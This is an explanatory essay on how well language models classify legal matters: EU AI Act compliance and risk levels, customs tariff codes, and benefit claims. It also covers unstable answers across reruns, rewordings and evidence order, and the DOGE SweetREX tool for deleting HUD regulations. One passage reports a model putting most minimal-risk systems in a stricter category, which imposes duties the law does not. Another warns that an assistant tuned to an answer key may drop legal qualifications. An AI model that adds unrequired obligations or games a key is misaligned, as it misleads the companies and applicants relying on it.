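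Suppose the experts score four documents 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a model scores them 1, 3, 4 and 5. The model misses one document by one point, so the average squared gap is 0.25. The gap expected by chance, found by pairing every expert score with every model score, is 4.75, so kappa is 1 − 0.25/4.75, or 0.95. A second model scores the documents 1, 5, 4 and 5. It also misses only one document, but by three points. Its average squared gap is 2.25 and the gap expected by chance is 5.75, so kappa is 0.61.

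Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, with a kappa of 0.863. It matched their median exactly on 72 of the 120 documents and missed by more than one point on only seven. These are the results for five of the ten models, with the last three columns showing how each model's scores compared with the experts' median:

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
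| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

OpenAI's small model o3 mini matched the experts exactly more often than o3 did, but its kappa was lower because its misses were larger.

The experts agreed with each other only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. One unusually strict rater and one unusually lenient one caused much of the disagreement. Without those two, alpha would have been about 0.79.

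Gemini's kappa of 0.863 and the experts' alpha of 0.651 do not show that Gemini outdid the experts, because alpha compares individual raters, while kappa here compares a model with the raters' median, which smooths out their individual differences. In a fairer comparison on 60 documents, the researchers replaced one expert with a model and checked which of the two came closer to the remaining experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an adequate substitute for any of the three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two of them, and the other seven models for none.

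Experts rated one document, about risk management in a credit-scoring system, 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so the key lists the system as very probably compliant. A model that gave the document a 1, as the dissenting expert did, would be off by four points, the largest possible miss, and kappa would weight this error 16 times as heavily as a one-point miss. The dissenter may have misread the document or been the only one to notice a real flaw, but the median is the same in both cases.

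### The direction of the errors

Two models with the same score can do different kinds of damage because their error profiles differ, meaning which errors they make, in which direction, and whom those errors affect. o3 mini rated compliance above the experts' median on 65 documents and below it on two, so a company relying on it would tend to overlook problems that the experts saw. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to be stricter than the experts, so a company using it would sometimes pay to fix things that they thought acceptable. People applying for a job or a loan would presumably prefer the stricter model's errors, even if the company would not.

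Telling a lenient model to be stricter can make its individual scores less accurate. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for scores that were "harsh but fair", its average overscoring fell from 0.458 points to 0.125. But its average error, ignoring direction, grew from 0.558 to 0.642 points, and kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722. The prompt seems to have offset overly generous scores with overly harsh ones, which improves the average but doesn't help a company whose document gets the wrong score.

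Removing the article's text lowered GPT-4o's kappa more, to 0.654, so the wording of the rule did affect its answers. But even with only the article's number, it agreed with the experts far better than chance, probably because it had seen the Act or discussions of it in training.

### Asking questions about the Act

A company unsure of its duties may ask a chatbot. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a challenge that the German company regenold ran from May to August 2026, with 110 open-ended questions about the AI Act. Five developers entered purpose-built assistants without seeing the questions. The organizers added three general systems for comparison: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with a basic tool for retrieving passages of the Act, and an unnamed model with built-in search.

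Each question had one to five criteria for a correct answer, and another model, GPT-5.4, marked each criterion pass or fail. The loose score is the share of all criteria that a system's answers met, and the strict score is the share of questions on which it met every criterion. The overall winner, an assistant from Pharos Labs, had a loose score of 95.4 percent and a strict score of 89.1 percent, or 98 questions out of 110. The weakest entrant had a loose score of 71.5 percent and a strict score of 62.7 percent.

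Strict scoring usually suits legal classification better, because a company that learns only two of the three conditions for an exemption may wrongly conclude that it is exempt. The two scores can differ greatly when a task has many criteria. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gives them long legal tasks such as reviewing contracts for a merger. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, released in November 2026, met 94.4 percent of the criteria but fully passed only 20.8 percent of the tasks. For comparison, a model with a 94.4 percent chance of meeting each of 27 independent criteria would meet all of them about 21 percent of the time.

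The specialist assistants had almost no advantage in correctness. GPT-5.5 with the basic retrieval tool scored 95.4 percent under loose grading and 89.4 percent under strict grading, about the same as the two best entrants, and both versions of GPT-5.5 beat the other three. Pharos Labs won overall largely because its answers were shorter and cited fewer unnecessary provisions. In a second round, where a simulated user doubted each answer and asked again, the strict scores of the four leading systems fell by 0.3 to about 4 points.

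Citations were less precise than answers. GPT-5.5 with web search found 99.1 percent of the expected articles and annexes, but only 89.7 percent of the expected references when the paragraph also had to be correct. For the model with built-in search, the figures were 83.0 and 53.6 percent. The paragraph matters because one paragraph of an article may impose a duty and the next may remove it. A reader given only the article number has to work out which applies.

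### The question that almost every system failed

The systems most often failed a question about Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The question asked whether an AI system used to structure or deduplicate information for one of these uses is high-risk. The criterion required a clear "no", so "not necessarily" counted as a failure. GPT-5.4 marked each of the eight systems' answers three times in each of the two rounds, and 45 of the 48 judgments were failures.

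"No" is usually right, because the Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. But a system on the list stays high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work. Software that sorts job applications by how reliable each applicant seems does this, unlike software that only deletes duplicates, but its developer could still describe it as structuring information. The question did not exclude software that profiles people, so "not necessarily" was more accurate than "no".

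The challenge's materials support this reading. In the second round, the organizers placed a prewritten conversation before each question, in which the assistant correctly explained that the exemption does not apply to profiling. Systems that took this explanation into account still failed.

Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference, since it assumes that a user wants an unambiguous answer. That is reasonable, and a chatbot that always replied "it depends" would be useless. But the criterion could have asked for an answer like "no, unless the system profiles people", which is both clear and correct.

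The second most-failed question, about software that detects patterns in past decisions, had the same criterion and 43 failures. Accepting the hedged answer to both questions would raise Pharos Labs' strict score only from 98 questions to 100, so the ranking of systems would hardly change. The greater danger is that a developer who tunes an assistant to this answer key will train it to leave out a qualification in the law.

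Some other failures are harder to excuse. One question described a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, licenses an AI system, adapts it and uses it under its own brand. The contractor therefore has to read about the duties of both providers and deployers (the Act's term for organizations that use a system). Pharos Labs mentioned only the provider duties, and 39 of the 48 judgments on this question were failures.

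The answer key for citations also has weak points. One question was whether the manufacturer of an industrial robot had to enter it in the EU's database of high-risk systems. Pharos Labs cited Article 49(1), which requires certain providers to register. The key listed Article 71(1), which sets up the database, so the answer was counted as missing a reference. A lawyer advising the manufacturer would probably want to read Article 49 first.

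Checking the marking would not have found these problems. A person reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's judgments and agreed with all of them, but GPT-5.4's instructions were to apply the criteria and never question them. One author wrote the key and a second reviewed it.

### Prohibited, high-risk or neither

In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can assign an AI system to the right risk level under the AI Act. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, write 339 short scenarios, specifying whether each should be prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk, and treated the specified level as the correct answer. They then gave each scenario to a smaller model, Mistral Small 3.2, along with relevant articles of the Act.

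The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For the high-risk level, precision is the share of scenarios the model classified as high-risk that were labeled high-risk, and recall is the share of scenarios labeled high-risk that the model classified correctly. F1 was 0.87 for prohibited systems, 0.85 for high-risk, 0.65 for limited-risk and 0.45 for minimal-risk. The model correctly classified only 29 percent of the minimal-risk scenarios and apparently classified most of the others as limited-risk. A company that relied on such a classification would take on duties the law does not impose. The prompt may have contributed to these errors because it included instructions to consider privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties, which are broader than the Act's own criteria.

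The scores make the labels look more reliable than they are. One scenario meant to be high-risk described a system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote. Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that it could count as prohibited instead, and they want legal experts to validate the labels.

The Act also does not define a "limited risk" category. The European Commission uses four levels when it explains the law to the public, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) counts only three: unacceptable, high and minimal. In the question challenge, a system that used the term "limited risk" had to add that it was not a legal definition, and 33 of the 48 judgments on that question were failures. So a model that listed four levels without comment would be right under one benchmark's answer key and wrong under the other's.

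### One code among thousands

A customs officer has far more categories to choose from. Under the Harmonized System, which more than 200 customs administrations use, every traded product has a code that determines its duty. The first six digits are the same worldwide, and the United States adds four more. For example, chapter 64 covers footwear, heading 6404 covers shoes with textile uppers, and subheading 6404.11 covers sports shoes with textile uppers.

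In *HSCodeComp*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested how accurately models assign ten-digit tariff codes to 632 products from an online marketplace. GPT-5 alone got all ten digits right for about 29 percent of the products. The best system, which combined GPT-5 with web search and product photos, reached 46.8 percent, compared with 95 percent for experienced human experts. That system got the first two digits right 82 percent of the time and the first six 62 percent of the time, so it often found the right part of the tariff but then chose the wrong branch. When the researchers gave it the experts' own written rules for these decisions, its score dropped to 43.8 percent.

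Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, built a test from rulings by US Customs and Border Protection. These rulings are legally binding, which gives the answer key an authority that the other tests' keys lack. On 200 rulings, GPT-5 got 25 percent of the ten-digit codes right. Yuvraj and Devarakonda, who work for a company offering tariff software, trained a model on about 18,000 other rulings, and it got 40 percent. The test may still be easier than real customs work. Another model wrote the product descriptions from the rulings with the correct code in view, so it may have included deciding details that an importer filling in a form might leave out.

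A newer system did little better on the Alibaba benchmark but raised doubts about the benchmark's answer key. In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) broke the task into fixed steps, such as identifying the product's material and function and then checking which goods each chapter excludes. Using Qwen3.6-plus, a Chinese model, the system matched the key's first six digits for 64.2 percent of the same 632 products. The researchers then reexamined the 226 that didn't match. A language model assessed each one against the tariff rules, and a customs expert confirmed or overruled the model's assessment.

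They found the system's code better supported in 96 cases and the key's in 34. In 83 cases specialists could reasonably disagree, and the remaining 13 had faulty descriptions or labels. For a pair of Nike running shoes, the key gave the catch-all code for other footwear, although 6404.11 specifically names training shoes. For a self-adhesive phone screen protector, the key gave the code for miscellaneous plastic articles, although another heading names self-adhesive plastic film.

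Counting the 96 and the 13 as correct would raise the system's accuracy to about 81.5 percent, not the 85.8 percent that Zhang and colleagues report. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the researchers checked only products on which the system and the key disagreed. A product that both got wrong still counts as correct.

To build their answer key, Yang and colleagues had two experts classify each product and a third settle disagreements. A fourth reclassified a tenth of the products and disagreed on only 2 percent of those. But the later audit implies that at least 15 percent of the key is wrong. The original experts may have shared habits that the tariff rules do not support, or the auditors may have been too lenient in judging their own system.

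Government lawyers can also miss things. US Labor Department attorneys spent months listing every state's requirements for unemployment insurance, and researchers turned the list into a benchmark. Standard retrieval systems answered 70 percent of its yes-or-no questions correctly. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call the benchmark's answer key "ostensible ground truth".

### Scores from late 2026

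Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and the newest scores mainly cover other kinds of legal work. On November 5, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which covers research tasks in US law, fully passing 55.77 percent of the tasks. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* reports that the open model Mistral Large 4 scored 27.33 percent on a set of tax tasks. It also announces a benchmark, made with the Talent Mobility Fund, for immigration, where agencies classify people every day. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, ranked first of 26 models on that benchmark, apparently with 75.44 percent.

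These scores are hard to compare with the older ones because the tasks and marking differ, but they show that models that score almost 90 percent on LegalBench's short questions can score much lower on longer work. They don't measure how today's best models would do on the tariff codes or the compliance documents, and the 2025 scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are a poor guide to that.

### Real files, missing facts and unsettled law

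Benchmark designers usually write each case so that someone can classify it, but Ruth's file might hold two pay stubs, a letter from the landlord, a form with one answer crossed out and a caseworker's note, most of which would have nothing to do with who buys the groceries. The experts who rated the fictional compliance documents gave them a median of 4 out of 5 for plausibility. But the compliance professionals whom Marino and colleagues interviewed described real assessments as long exchanges between lawyers, technical staff and regulators, and the benchmark reduces this to a single reading of a single document.

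A real file may also lack the fact that decides the case. In Ruth's case, a careful caseworker would sometimes say she cannot decide until she knows how often the roommates eat together. The compliance benchmark had no score for that answer. Its instructions also discouraged the human raters from choosing the middle score whenever they were uncertain. They could mark a document as difficult, but they rarely did. A benefits agency could build a better test by removing the decisive fact from some of its old files and giving credit only to a model that asks for it. Even this test would not catch a false fact, such as the mistaken telephone note in New Jersey, because the file would look complete.

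When the law is unsettled, the answer key for scoring a model is partly a prediction of how the law will be interpreted. No court had interpreted the AI Act when the experts rated the compliance documents in 2025, and the technical standards meant to spell out its duties were unfinished. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* finds that the Act's criteria are often abstract and need further evaluation. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners who classify AI systems under the Act, describes applying the rules as "far from straightforward". The question challenge used the law as it stood on May 1, 2026. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on May 19 (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026), and amendments that set new deadlines entered into force on July 27. Parts of the challenge's key may therefore already be out of date.

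## Whether like cases receive like answers

Suppose Ruth's neighbor Nadia is in the same situation. She has a roommate who earns the same wages as Carl, and they share three dinners a week but otherwise keep their food separate. Officials could reasonably read "customarily" either way, so an expert might accept "one household" or "two" for either woman. But if the agency's model results in Ruth getting $306 a month and Nadia getting nothing, the agency has treated them unequally, and an accuracy score would not reveal it. A program could also treat all applicants alike and be wrong about most of them, for example by refusing everyone.

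Courts take treating like cases alike seriously, even when either result might be defensible. James Shull, a Virginia judge, settled a hard child custody dispute by tossing a coin, and the state's supreme court permanently removed him from the bench.

### The same question, twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) recounts Shull's case and tests language models for a similar element of chance. The researchers took 500 US federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented, so competent lawyers had disagreed about every one. A model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. The researchers then put each question to three models 20 times, in identical words and at temperature 0, the least random setting.

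Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. One differing reply in 20 was enough to count a question as unstable, so GPT-4o's figure does not mean that it answered 43 percent of the questions at random. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments.

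The companies do not disclose enough to explain why answers still vary at temperature 0. One likely cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the server and how busy it is. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

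The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, although that is more than the approximately 12 expected if their instability were unrelated. An agency that identifies the risky cases for one model therefore can't assume that the same cases are the risky ones for another.

### The same facts in other words

Ruth and Nadia would not submit identical text, so an agency also needs to know how much wording affects the answer. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested this by rephrasing each of five questions 2,000 times. Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, describe how ChatGPT's answers changed with the phrasing. They built a competing product, which they report was perfectly consistent in a smaller version of Choi's test.

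In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein reexamined examples published by supporters of using language models to interpret legal texts, including Judge Newsom's "landscaping" query. They found that small changes to the model, its settings or the input could often have altered the outcome of a case. They compare a single query to surveying one consumer with questions made up on the spot.

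Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models about 138 insurance claims, using nine forms of the same question. One form ended "yes or no?", another "no or yes?", and others asked whether the model agreed that the claim was covered. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion under all nine forms for only five claims. For another 63, its conclusion differed under one form. This was a harsh test, because some forms were convoluted enough to confuse people too, and most of the models were small.

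Newer models seem less likely to change their answers when a question is reworded in ordinary ways. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. But the test used only ten pairs, and its questions were moral rather than legal.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is the closest test to the work of a benefits office. Models were told to rewrite 1,000 complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles while keeping every fact. The styles were meant to sound like people of different ages, education levels, social status and locations. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini then decided whether each complaint deserved money, another remedy, or nothing. Complaints in older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better on average,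 but no gap in the share receiving money exceeded half a percentage point.

Individual results were less stable. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3 percent of the time. These rates are low partly because the models rarely awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it to 8.6 percent of the texts, which implies that when one version of a complaint won money, another version would not have about 22 percent of the time. For GPT-5-mini, the figure is about 28 percent.

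Some rewrites changed a fact that mattered. One AI auditor flagged 3.3 percent of a sample for this and another flagged 11.7 percent, but GPT-4o-mini's decisions were nearly as unstable among the rewrites that passed the check. Priest also tried converting every complaint into one plain style before the decision. This nearly eliminated the average gap between education levels in GPT-4o-mini's decisions, but it did not make individual decisions reliably more stable, probably because a standardized text is still one wording among many.

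All these complaints were in English. An applicant may write in another language, and translation can change a deciding fact. If Ruth wrote "compartimos la cocina" in Spanish, she would probably mean that she and Carl share the kitchen. But "cocina" can also mean cooking, and the translation "we share the cooking" would count against her. An agency could test for this by running the same files in each language its applicants use.

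### Which evidence comes last

A caseworker has to put the documents in a file in some order, and that order should not affect the result. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested whether it does, using six simplified Polish criminal cases. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty) in 720 trials. The incriminating evidence came last in about half of the trials, and the exonerating evidence came last in the rest. In about half the trials, the model also gave an interim rating after the first batch of evidence. The researchers compared the ratings with those of Polish judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and laypeople from an earlier experiment.

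| Who rated guilt | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Gap | Gap with an interim rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 was less sensitive to order than its predecessor or the people, though the comparison is not exact because the people read the cases in Polish and the models read them in English. The last column matters for offices that work in stages, since a model asked for a preliminary view at intake may give later documents more weight in its final answer. Instructions did not reliably reduce the effect, and telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating widened the gap by 0.39 points. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 hardly changed the average ratings, so randomness does not explain the effect.

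Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, found order effects in harder disputes. They used 15 split appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales, had models write arguments for both sides, and asked other models to pick the winner. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 percent of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 to 17 percent for GPT-5.1, 16 to 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58 percent for the small GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning.

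Some of these changes would have happened without the swap. When Gemini decided the cases with no arguments, it gave its usual answer about 92 percent of the time. Two runs would therefore disagree in roughly 8 to 15 percent of trials, so the 11 percent of its results that changed with the swap may be ordinary randomness. Claude gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time at the setting where the swap changed 18 percent of its results. Two of its runs would disagree in only 3 to 6 percent of trials, which suggests that order had a real effect.

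### When the model changes

Even if an agency always arranges its files the same way, a new version of the model may respond to different things in them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to US federal judges. GPT-4o's decisions were strongly affected by precedent but not by a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant. The judges showed the opposite pattern. A later version of the study (2026) repeated the test with newer models and found a sympathy effect in half of those that could read the full case documents. GPT-4o had worked from summaries, so the fuller documents may account for part of the difference.

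If a benefits agency switched models in June, it could decide identical claims from March and July differently, as if the rule had changed. But a legislature publishes a new rule and its date, while a vendor can replace the model behind a product name without telling the agency's staff, let alone Nadia.

Vendors also offer dated releases, such as the December 11, 2025 release of GPT-5.2 that Bessis and colleagues used. An agency that specifies one should see no unexpected changes in the model until the vendor retires it. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis ran their order test, so they had to rerun the original prompts on its successor to get a valid comparison. An agency running an open model on its own computers could keep the same version for as long as it liked.

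Regularly rerunning old cases can reveal an unannounced change to a model. When Priest resubmitted texts that GPT-4o-mini had decided earlier, 97.2 percent of the decisions matched, with no sign of a shift in either direction. But an agency can interpret such a figure only if it has already measured how often the unchanged model gives different answers to the same text.

### How consistent the officials are

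None of this shows that people would treat Ruth and Nadia more equally. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of US asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. These are extremes, and the cases were not identical, but applicants do not choose their judge, and differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

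Some models have also followed clear law more consistently than judges in at least one experiment. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated a test first given to US federal judges. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every case, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 75 percent of cases, all more often than the judges. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout followed it less often than the judges. A judge may deliberately depart from the law because the result seems unjust, but the outcome then depends on which judge hears the case.

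When one model handles every case, the outcome no longer depends on whether a person is assigned a strict or lenient official. It still depends partly on the wording and order of the file, and on hard questions this effect can be considerable. For routine claims under a clear rule, the best current models would probably treat people more equally than a large staff does. The evidence for this is still indirect, because none of these experiments gave the same benefit files to models and caseworkers.

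### 100,000 claims

A system can make fewer mistakes than the staff and still treat one group much worse. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims. Its officers get 5 percent wrong, with the errors spread evenly. A model gets 2 percent wrong, but all its errors concern people over 21 who live with their parents and buy and cook their own food. It wrongly counts half of them as part of their parents' household.

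| Type of household | Claims | Officers' errors | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults living with parents, separate food | 4,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Everyone else | 96,000 | 4,800 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

The officers harm 3,000 more people than the model does, but the model makes ten times as many mistakes about adults living with their parents. If officers' errors are independent, someone whom one officer wrongly refused would have a 95 percent chance of a correct decision from another, whereas someone the model wrongly refused would probably get the same answer on reapplying.

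The model's errors are easier to find, but only if someone looks for a pattern. A random audit of 500 claims would turn up about 25 errors by the officers or 10 by the model, so an auditor who only counted errors would prefer the model. Sorting the errors by household type would show that all 10 of the model's errors came from a group of about 20 claims.

The agency could then find all the model's mistakes by rechecking 4,000 files, whereas it would have to reopen all 100,000 to find the officers' mistakes. It could also send this type of household to officers until the model was fixed. The combined system would then make 200 errors, all in this group, which is far fewer than either the model or the officers would make alone.

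The concentrated error may also be discrimination. Suppose members of an ethnic minority file 20,000 of the 100,000 claims but 60 percent of the claims in the affected group. The model would then wrongly decide 1,200 of their claims, or 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for everyone else. The officers wrongly decided 5 percent of each group's claims, so switching to the model would leave the minority slightly worse off while everyone else gained.

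Under EU law, a neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. An agency would struggle to justify misreading the household rule, because the misreading serves no purpose. A constitutional claim in the United States would be harder to make without a discriminatory purpose.

Human errors are usually less scattered than the example assumes. The Miami figures suggest that they can cluster around particular officials, and officials can share prejudices. An agency should therefore sort its officers' errors by type of household and by officer before concluding that the model treats like cases less equally than the officers do.

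### What a fixed model achieves

Fixing the model version and setting the temperature to 0 mainly makes the same text get the same answer, though not always on a vendor's servers. This repeatability is still useful because a reviewer can reproduce Ruth's result, change one fact in her file and see whether the answer changes.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test of labeling contracts, the small model Qwen-3.5-4B labeled 17 of 30 items correctly every time and repeated the same wrong label on two others. Three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same answer to all 138 insurance claims when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Removing the randomness can also make a model less accurate. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of models that grade other models' writing, found that forcing a model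 to give the same rating every time reduced its agreement with human judges.

Repeatability also doesn't guarantee that Ruth and Nadia get the same answer, because their files are worded differently. If the model gives "one household" and "two households" nearly equal probability for their arrangement, a fixed setting may produce "two households" for Ruth's wording and "one household" for Nadia's every time. The agency would see two stable answers and no sign that the probabilities were close in either case.

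The agency could learn more by running each file several times with the wording and the order of the documents changed. A majority vote of the results helps only a little. In Priest's test, a vote across three standard styles reduced disagreement between versions of a complaint from 4.1 to 3.6 percent with GPT-4o-mini. A split result is more useful as a warning. An official could then decide what "customarily" means for roommates who share three dinners a week, and the agency could apply that reading to both women.

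## Whether human review makes the decision a human one

An official who decides what "customarily" means for roommates who share three dinners a week has made a legal judgment. It is less clear whether a caseworker has made one if she clicks "approve" on Ruth's file with "one household" already filled in. All four views rely on a human reviewer at some point, even if only to check code or a model's early drafts.

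One test is to imagine that the model had written the opposite. If the caseworker would have approved "two households" just as readily, her review made no difference and the model classified Ruth. If she would have looked at the grocery receipts and changed the answer, the decision is hers even when she agrees with the model. Her agreement alone doesn't show whether she would have corrected a wrong answer, because a careful reviewer of a good model and a careless reviewer of any model both approve nearly everything.

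### A spreadsheet for deleting regulations

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) regulates matters such as sex discrimination in mortgage assistance. In 2025 members of DOGE, the body that ended the humanities grants, gave HUD's staff an AI tool for finding regulations to delete. They named it SweetREX after Christopher Sweet, who according to WIRED was a third-year university student when he joined DOGE's team at HUD. The slides and instructions became public through a Freedom of Information Act request by Democracy Forward, a nonprofit legal organization. The organization's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* dates the emails containing the instructions to late May and early June 2025.

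The records, released as DOGE's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describe the process. The tool took each section of HUD's regulations, fetched the statutes that the section cites as its authority, and gave both to a language model. This produced a spreadsheet with one row per section. A column headed "Statutorily Required" held a YES or a NO with an explanation, and other columns listed individual clauses to delete from sections that would otherwise stay. Staff responded in yellow cells by choosing AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. They could use EXCLUDE when, for example, another rulemaking already covered the section. The tool ignored anything they typed outside the yellow cells.

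The tool used the finished spreadsheet to draft a marked-up regulation and the legal documents needed to change it. These included a notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites public comment before a change takes effect, and a direct final rule, a faster route for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. HUD's lawyers would edit the drafts and send them to the White House office that reviews regulations. After the public commented, the tool would group comments that made similar arguments, staff would choose which arguments to accept, and the tool would draft the final rule.

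Public comment is an important safeguard against mistaken deletions because people who depend on a rule may know why it exists. Under this plan, the lawyers would receive those people's objections as summaries written by the software that had recommended the deletion.

### How the form steered the reviewer

The instructions started from the position that the proposed eliminations were "the default case". What a reviewer had to do next depended on the tool's finding and her response:

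| Tool's finding | Reviewer's response | Reasons to write | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | Agree, so delete | None | Review of the section ends |
| Not required | Disagree, so keep | Three or four sentences | Look for clauses to delete |
| Required | Agree, so keep | None | Look for clauses to delete |
| Required | Disagree, so delete | About one sentence | Review of the section ends |

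Whichever route they took, staff who deleted a section had only some columns for contact details and legal recommendations left to complete, while staff who kept one had to search a second time for something to cut. The instructions also invited staff to add deletions that the tool had missed, while a substantive rewrite was "a last resort".

Writing three or four sentences to explain why one regulation should be kept might take a reviewer five minutes. At that rate, she would need 25 hours to explain why she wanted to keep 300 sections. If she agreed with the tool on all 300, she would not have to write any explanations.

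The form also made reviewers give one answer to two questions, whether a statute required a section and whether HUD should delete it. A statute often lets an agency make a rule without requiring it to, so a reviewer might agree that no statute required a section and still think that HUD needed it. To keep the section, she had to choose DISAGREE even though she agreed with the legal finding, because choosing AGREE also approved the deletion. Even a complete count of the disagreements would therefore not show how often the tool had misread the law, unless someone also read the explanations.

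Only some of the tool's nine criteria concerned legal authority. The first four covered matters such as whether a regulation had a clear basis in the best reading of its statute. Three others concerned whether it cost private parties more than it benefited the public, held back innovation or economic development, or put undue burdens on small businesses. DOGE itself described these three as high-level policy considerations or judgments. The last two covered redundant text and classification by race. DOGE derived the list from an executive order and from *Loper Bright*, the ruling that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. That ruling does not help decide whether a housing rule costs small firms too much. The inputs DOGE listed on a slide were legal texts, with no cost data, so a reviewer would have had little evidence for checking such a finding.

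An administration that campaigned on deregulation may reasonably prefer to delete optional rules, and a human made that choice. But that preference can't justify a finding that a rule is optional, because whether Congress required a section doesn't depend on what the administration prefers. Under the default, a staff lawyer who read the statute differently from the tool still had to explain the disagreement.

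The process also had real safeguards. The lead counsel of each program group had to sign off on every section, later reviewers could record a conflict with earlier ones, and staff could defend a rule as essential to the department's mission even if no statute required it. But DOGE planned to go over the staff's changes with them, joined by lawyers only "at times" and "when they are available".

In Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem conclude that the recommendations were treated as presumptively correct. They also point out that a US agency may not base a rule on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. If the model gave weight to such a factor, the agency did too, without knowing it. This objection is much weaker when a lawyer reads the statute and reaches her own conclusion, because her reasons can then support the rule, but it applies fully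 when she clicks AGREE and the tool's explanation goes into the draft.

### What the staff found, and what became of the rules

DOGE promised a 93 percent saving in time. Its slides estimated that drafting the rulemaking documents would take ten hours per section without AI and half an hour with it, and that analyzing more than 100,000 public comments would take ten hours without AI and 12 minutes with it. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a former Labor Department employee who called the assumptions about reviewing comments "wildly incorrect", since the review often took weeks even for rules that the department wanted out quickly. The slides also listed the legal research as automated, so a lawyer who repeated it to check the tool would have lost some of the time saved.

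DOGE soon cited HUD as a success. A presentation dated July 1, 2025 credited the department with "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections", in the wording preserved by News Sniffer's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations*. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reported this as 1,083 deleted regulations, but a decision could also have been to keep a section. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that the work took less than two weeks. If that included the staff's review, and a lawyer needs an hour to check one section against its statute, HUD would have needed about 14 lawyers working full time on the review.

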